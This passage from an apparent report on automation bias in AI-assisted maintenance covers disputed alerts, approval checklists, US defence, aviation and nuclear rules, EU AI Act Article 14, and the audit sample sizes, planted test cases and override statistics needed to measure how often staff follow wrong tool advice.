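Someone has to choose the safe default before any dispute arises, when no aircraft is waiting. If the 2% risk is spread evenly over the 100 hours, each flight hour adds about $1,000 in expected failure costs. Grounding the helicopter for a day when it would have flown four hours then makes sense if the delay costs less than about $4,000. If a crash would cost $50 million, that threshold rises to about $40,000. The risk may not be spread evenly, however. G-REDL's gearbox failed 36 flying hours after maintenance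 staff found the particle. For the tanker's hydraulic pump, whose failure is less likely to kill anyone, a sensible default might be to keep flying, but only to bases that have a spare.

The one-day limit prevents the default from becoming the decision through delay. Without it, a busy laboratory could keep a sound helicopter out of service for weeks, or a squadron with a more permissive default could fly the disputed gearbox until the next inspection. If the day passes without a resolution, the alert stands at this failure cost, but the maintainer's verdict would stand if the failure cost were $1 million.

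If the crew replaces the gearbox, the repair shop takes it apart and reports whether it was failing, slightly worn or healthy. If the gearbox stays in, the record remains open until the next planned inspection, because the lack of a failure so far doesn't prove that the alert was false. The developers then add the result to the training data and mark it as a disputed case, so that they can check whether the tool is less accurate on disputed cases than on others. The maintainer and the reviewer should also get the result, because otherwise they may never learn which of their judgements were right.

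## Approving the tool and checking reliance after it is in use

The procedure for settling a disputed alert uses figures that can go out of date, such as the tool's detection rate and how reliably maintainers find faults themselves. Someone has to check those figures before the organisation adopts the tool and keep checking them afterwards. Official rules and guidance cover how to test software in some detail but contain very little about testing the people who use it.

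### What to see before approving a tool

Whoever approves a tool should first find out what it will replace, because a tool that takes over from an inspector or a screening committee needs much stronger evidence than one that only advises them.

| What to ask for | What it should show |
|---|---|
| **Accuracy on the organisation's own equipment** | Misses and false alerts separately, with the number of real faults behind each figure |
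| **The decision threshold** | The costs that justify it, including the cost of a rare disaster |
| **A trial with the organisation's own staff** | How often people follow right and wrong advice that contradicts a judgement they have already recorded |
| **Records** | Enough detail to reconstruct what the tool recommended and what the person saw |
| **Authority** | Who can change the threshold or switch the tool off, and what result would make them do so |

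The staff trial is the item most likely to be missing. It needs to include a fair number of wrong recommendations, because if staff accept ten out of 50, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%. Even that rough estimate is much better than using a rate measured in students or pathologists.

EPRI recommends recording the confidence threshold, the model version, the possible ratings and the data the model used for each condition report that software rates. Without this information, an investigator who later finds a wrongly dismissed report can't tell whether the model, the threshold or the input caused the error. If the tool advises a person, the record should also include that person's first judgement and what the screen displayed.

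EPRI's guidance also includes an example accountability chart. It makes a group accountable for retraining, starting and stopping the model, but nobody accountable for changing the threshold. That gap is strange, because lowering the threshold slightly could let hundreds more reports bypass the committee.

EPRI advises plants to build in an emergency stop for the software, which is useful only if people can still do the work themselves. If the software handles 6,000 reports a year, the committee will have about 115 more to read each week when the software is switched off.

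### US defence policy

DoD's *Condition-Based Maintenance Plus for Materiel Maintenance* (2020), Instruction 4151.22, is the US military's current policy on predictive maintenance. It requires the services to use the approach on existing weapons where it is technically feasible, improves availability and is cost-effective, and to fund it, train staff and monitor the results. A DoD manual (2024) builds on this policy and bases predictive maintenance on reliability-centred maintenance, a method of choosing maintenance tasks by studying how equipment fails and what each failure would do.

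The instruction doesn't mention overrides or how often maintainers follow wrong advice. It requires training in the principles of maintenance, and its measures cover equipment and cost. One of those measures, the ratio of scheduled to unscheduled maintenance, could improve because of automation bias. Suppose a squadron does 100 scheduled and 100 unscheduled repairs a year. If it starts replacing 50 sound parts a year because of false alerts, the ratio rises from 1.0 to 1.5, although the equipment is no more reliable.

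The Navy applies the policy to ships through the *Condition-Based Maintenance Plus and Reliability-Centered Maintenance Policy for Ships* (2022), issued by the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which builds and maintains them. The NAVSEA policy requires onboard software to analyse the data and give the crew recommendations, so that the system works when the ship is out of contact. Staff ashore evaluate and update the algorithms. This division is sensible because one crew sees too few failures to judge a tool, but the shore staff need to know which recommendations the crew rejected and what condition the parts turned out to be in.

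The policy has two exclusions. The director of nuclear propulsion keeps responsibility for everything to do with nuclear propulsion plants, including their non-nuclear components, and the director of strategic systems programmes keeps responsibility for ballistic missiles and other strategic weapon systems. NAVSEA (2023) repeated both exclusions in a related instruction. Those two offices decide whether to use predictive maintenance on the systems they oversee, so approval for a destroyer's fuel pumps doesn't carry over to the pumps in a submarine's propulsion plant.

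### Aviation guidance

The US Federal Aviation Administration covers helicopter monitoring systems in Miscellaneous Guidance 15, a chapter of Advisory Circular (AC) 29-2C. Under this guidance, a system receives "maintenance credit" when the regulator approves it to add to, replace or intervene in an established maintenance practice. The more serious the consequences of a wrong reading, the more evidence the applicant must provide. A 2022 circular, AC 43-218, covers operators that want to use aircraft health data in their approved maintenance programmes. Advisory circulars describe an acceptable way to comply with the rules but are not binding.

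The idea of credit is useful in other industries too. A maintainer who hurries through a scheduled inspection because the tool reported nothing has in effect given the tool credit that no regulator approved. Reviewers won't notice this if they assess only the sensor and the algorithm when approving the tool.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. They cover human factors, AI that assists people, and AI that works alongside them. EASA took comments until February 2026 and planned a second proposal to apply the specifications to particular parts of aviation. An airline can use the 2025 text as a checklist, but a proposal doesn't authorise anyone to drop an inspection.

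### US nuclear rules and the 2024 principles

Two US regulations matter most for the nuclear tools described earlier. The maintenance rule, 10 CFR 50.65, requires a plant to assess and manage the added risk from maintenance before starting the work. Criterion XVI of Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50 requires the plant to promptly identify and correct conditions adverse to quality. If a condition is significant, the plant must also find the cause and prevent it from happening again. Both rules apply whether a person or a program did the screening, so a plant can't excuse a missed problem by citing the software's confidence score.

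EPRI reported in 2022 that the NRC had generally welcomed AI and planned to draft a regulatory framework for it. Early signs were that the agency would focus on technology that directly affects plant operations, not on administrative work such as screening reports. That distinction seems too simple, because a wrongly dismissed report about a safety valve can affect operations as much as a faulty control signal.

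In September 2024 the NRC and its British and Canadian counterparts published joint principles, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They advise developers to apply existing safety engineering, consider human and organisational factors, and manage an AI system throughout its life. They also say that the care a system needs depends on the consequences of its failure and how much it does without human involvement. The principles are not binding, and they do not set an acceptable rate at which users follow wrong advice.

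A presidential order of May 2025 directed the NRC to finish a wholesale revision of its regulations by November 2026, so plants should check the current wording of both regulations before relying on a procedure written under the old text.

### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people who oversee them to remain aware of automation bias, a possible tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names and, as far as they know, the first named in any EU law.

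The duty to enable awareness of automation bias is weaker than it sounds because it falls on the provider, the company that develops the system, while the bias occurs among the staff of the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The deployer must assign oversight to competent people, but Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the awareness duty doesn't extend to it. A provider can put a warning on the screen, though it can't control whether a night shift is understaffed or whether a manager asks for reasons only when someone overrides the tool. Awareness may not help much either, since many students in the life-support experiments followed the wrong diagnosis despite explicit warnings.

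Enforcement would also be difficult because a regulator would have to show that automation bias had occurred, which often requires knowing what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that technical standards should refer to current research on automation bias. That would help if the standards required test results, such as how often trained users accept wrong advice. They should also require results on how often users reject good advice, since Article 14's wording on bias covers only over-reliance.

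Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems because standards and national authorities were not ready. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the supporting standards, on quality management, had appeared by then.

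Many maintenance tools may never come under these rules. The Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It affects civil aviation indirectly, by requiring the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when writing aviation rules on AI safety components.

A nuclear plant's tool could come under Annex III, which covers safety components used in supplying electricity. The 2026 amendments narrow that category by excluding systems used only for non-safety aspects of efficiency, convenience or quality control, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. On a plain reading, the category would exclude a program that sorts reports about broken office lights but may well include one that can dismiss a report about an emergency pump. A supplier has an incentive to describe the second program as an efficiency tool to keep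 it out of the category.

A high-risk system already in use before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendments also softened the existing duty to train staff to understand AI. Organisations must now take measures to support that understanding but don't have to guarantee any particular level of it.

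| Rule or guidance | Status in late 2026 | What it requires on human reliance |
|---|---|---|
| **DoD Instruction 4151.22** | In force since 2020 | Nothing specific |
| **NAVSEA ship policy** | Issued in 2022; leaves nuclear propulsion and strategic weapons to other offices | Nothing specific |
| **FAA circulars** | Guidance, not binding | No set limit on following wrong advice |
| **EASA specifications** | Proposed in November 2025 | Human factors, in the proposed text |
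| **US nuclear regulations** | Binding, but subject to the revision ordered in 2025 | Nothing specific to AI |
| **Three-regulator nuclear principles** | Advice published in 2024 | General attention to human factors |
| **EU AI Act, Article 14** | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers must enable awareness of automation bias |

An organisation that complies with everything in the table may still not know how often its staff follow wrong advice, so it has to find this out itself.

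### How many missed reports an audit can find

Suppose software screens 6,000 condition reports a year without human review and wrongly dismisses 0.2% of them. It misses

6,000 × 0.002 = 12

reports that needed someone's attention. If people audit a random 5%, they read 300 reports and can expect to find

12 × 0.05 = 0.6

of the 12. In more than half of all years they will find none, and a manager may report that the audit was clean.

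EPRI recommends auditing 5–10% of reports in the long run. The table shows what samples of different sizes can achieve if the software misses 12 reports. The costs are based on the $112 per report that one utility spent on screening by hand.

| Reports audited | Misses expected in the sample | Chance of finding none | Highest plausible miss rate if none found | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **300 (5%)** | 0.6 | 54% | 1.0% | $33,600 |
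| **600 (10%)** | 1.2 | 28% | 0.5% | $67,200 |
| **3,000 (50%)** | 6 | 0.02% | 0.1% | $336,000 |

The fourth column is the upper limit with 95% confidence. If the true miss rate is r, the chance of finding no misses in n audited reports is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% with r = 0.1% gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.

It takes about 3,000 audited reports with no misses to show that the miss rate is below 0.1%. When an audit finds no misses, the upper limit on the rate is roughly three divided by the number of reports audited. After 300 reports with no misses, the rate could still be 1%, or 60 missed reports a year.

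At 300 audits a year, reaching 3,000 takes ten years. By then the plant will probably have retrained the model several times, so the early audits will cover versions no longer in use. A good tool can also fail the test. If the true miss rate is 0.05%, the chance of finding no misses in 3,000 reports is only about 22%. If the audit finds one, the plant needs about 4,700 reports in total to support the same 0.1% limit.

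A plant can find more misses with the same number of audits by sampling more heavily from the reports where the software's confidence was lowest. Suppose nine of the 12 misses are among the 600 lowest-confidence reports. Auditing 150 of those and 150 of the other 5,400 would find, on average, 2.3 misses instead of 0.6, and the chance of finding none would drop from 54% to about 7%. At Exelon, where Alvey and colleagues proposed no further review for reports below a 50% probability of being significant, the reports just under 50% would be an obvious place to look. The plant should keep sampling the rest at random, because the software can also be wrong when its confidence is high. To estimate the total number of misses, the plant must then count each miss found among the 600 as four and each one found among the rest as 36.

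Auditors also make mistakes. EPRI informally estimates that people get 1–2% of highly important ratings and more than 25% of trend codes wrong. If auditors wrongly upgrade 1% of 300 harmless reports, they will produce about three false misses, or five for each real one. A second person should therefore review each disagreement before anyone concludes that the software has failed.

Auditors can also make the opposite mistake and approve a wrong dismissal, which is harder to notice. If they recognise only 80% of wrongly dismissed reports, 3,000 clean audits put the miss rate below 0.125%, and the plant needs about 3,750 clean audits to put it below 0.1%.

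Audits also provide new human judgements for training the next model, which shouldn't learn from the software's own ratings. EPRI recommends sampling more heavily when a system is new or has just changed. Reading half the reports in the first year and 5–10% after that would take a lot of work, but it would find the worst problems before the committee gets out of practice.

### Planted test cases

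An organisation can plant cases whose correct answers it already knows, rather than wait for rare errors. Airports do this when they project images of fake weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags. "Reliance drills" similarly test staff for over-reliance.

A plant could test the classifier on 100 old reports of serious problems, which staff first rewrite as a worker might write them today. If the classifier dismisses none of them, the plant can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 3% of serious reports like these. The test takes a few days, while random audits might take years to turn up that many serious reports. The old reports must not come from the classifier's training data, or it may recognise them.

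The organisation tests staff by planting wrong recommendations. Suppose that over a year a screening committee sees 60 serious reports with a low rating already filled in, and corrects 48 of them. Its detection rate is 80%, with a plausible range of 68% to 88%. The same method can measure how well auditors do. The test should also include surprising recommendations that are correct, because otherwise a committee could get a perfect score by rejecting everything odd.

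Sixty planted errors a year may be far more than the committee would otherwise see. Since people tend to check a tool more carefully after seeing it fail, the 80% is probably higher than the committee's usual performance. Planting fewer errors would be more realistic but would give a less precise estimate.

Staff should know that planted cases exist but not which ones they are. A supervisor must be able to intercept each one before it affects real equipment or enters the maintenance history. For aircraft, that means planting cases in a simulator or in a review of past data, not on the flight line. If managers use the results to punish people, staff will focus on spotting the planted cases.

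### Override rates by outcome

An override rate on its own is nearly impossible to interpret. Suppose people overrode 15% of a tool's recommendations last year and 10% this year. The tool may have improved, people may have stopped checking it, or they may still check but have lost the skill to notice errors. The table gives a hypothetical example of each, for 1,000 recommendations a year.

| | Last year | Better tool | Complacency | Lost skill |
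|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong recommendations** | 200 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| **Wrong ones overridden** | 110 (55%) | 55 (55%) | 70 (35%) | 60 (30%) |
| **Right ones overridden** | 40 (5%) | 45 (5%) | 30 (4%) | 40 (5%) |
| **Overall override rate** | 15% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| **Wrong ones accepted** | 90 | 45 | 130 | 140 |
| **Necessary checks completed** | 95% | 95% | 60% | 95% |
| **Accuracy without the tool** | 90% | 90% | 90% | 75% |

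A dashboard showing only the overall rate would look the same in the last three columns. But a better tool halves the number of wrong recommendations people accept, while complacency or lost skill raises that number by about half.

Separating overrides by outcome shows the improvement. This requires finding out what was true after both acceptances and overrides, through teardowns, later inspections or audits. For condition reports, EPRI suggests saving a copy of the software's rating and comparing it with the final record. The comparison identifies every rating that somebody later changed, but not wrong ratings that nobody reviewed again.

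The organisation can also run the old and new versions of the tool on the same set of past cases. If the new version makes far fewer mistakes, at least part of the fall in the override rate is due to a better tool rather than overreliance. The organisation should also check whether the alert threshold changed. A higher threshold lowers the override rate by producing fewer doubtful alerts, but it also means that more failing parts get no alert at all.

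People accept more wrong recommendations both when they become complacent and when they lose skill, so outcomes alone don't show which has happened. To help distinguish the two, a supervisor can measure whether maintainers check alerts by picking accepted alerts at random and asking for a detail from the readings behind each one. Maintainers who can't supply it probably aren't checking. If they can, but still accept many wrong alerts, the supervisor should test their skill next.

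Small units will struggle to do any of this alone. With 20 wrong recommendations a year instead of 200, the drop from 55% to 35% would mean seven overrides instead of 11, which could easily be chance. Squadrons with the same aircraft should pool their figures.

### Working without the tool

The most direct test of skill is to have people work without the tool. If screeners do one shift in ten unaided, they will handle about 100 of the 1,000 cases in the example by themselves. That is roughly the number needed in each year for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 75%. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% with the same chance would take nearly 700 cases a year, so small losses will go unnoticed for some time.

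Unaided shifts also give people practice, which may matter more than the measurement. The doctors who became worse at detecting tumours after several months of working with AI still had their training, but they had presumably spent less time searching for themselves. Staff who join after the tool arrives may never acquire the skill, and a comparison with last year's average won't show this if experienced staff keep the average up.

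The tool can keep running in the background during these periods, with a supervisor watching for anything urgent. For the gearbox whose failure costs $5 million, even that is too risky if it delays an alert, because following the tool works better than relying on the inspection alone. A judge-first record, in which the maintainer records a judgement before seeing the tool's output, is better there because it measures unaided judgement on every shift and the alert still arrives before the helicopter flies.

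Not every skill is worth this effort. If software assigns trend codes well and people can easily correct its mistakes, a plant loses little when its staff forget how to assign them by hand. The plant should protect the skills it would need if the tool stopped working and those it uses to audit the tool. If auditors come to recognise only half of the wrongly dismissed reports, 3,000 clean audits show only that the miss rate is below 0.2%, which could still mean nearly 12 missed reports a year.
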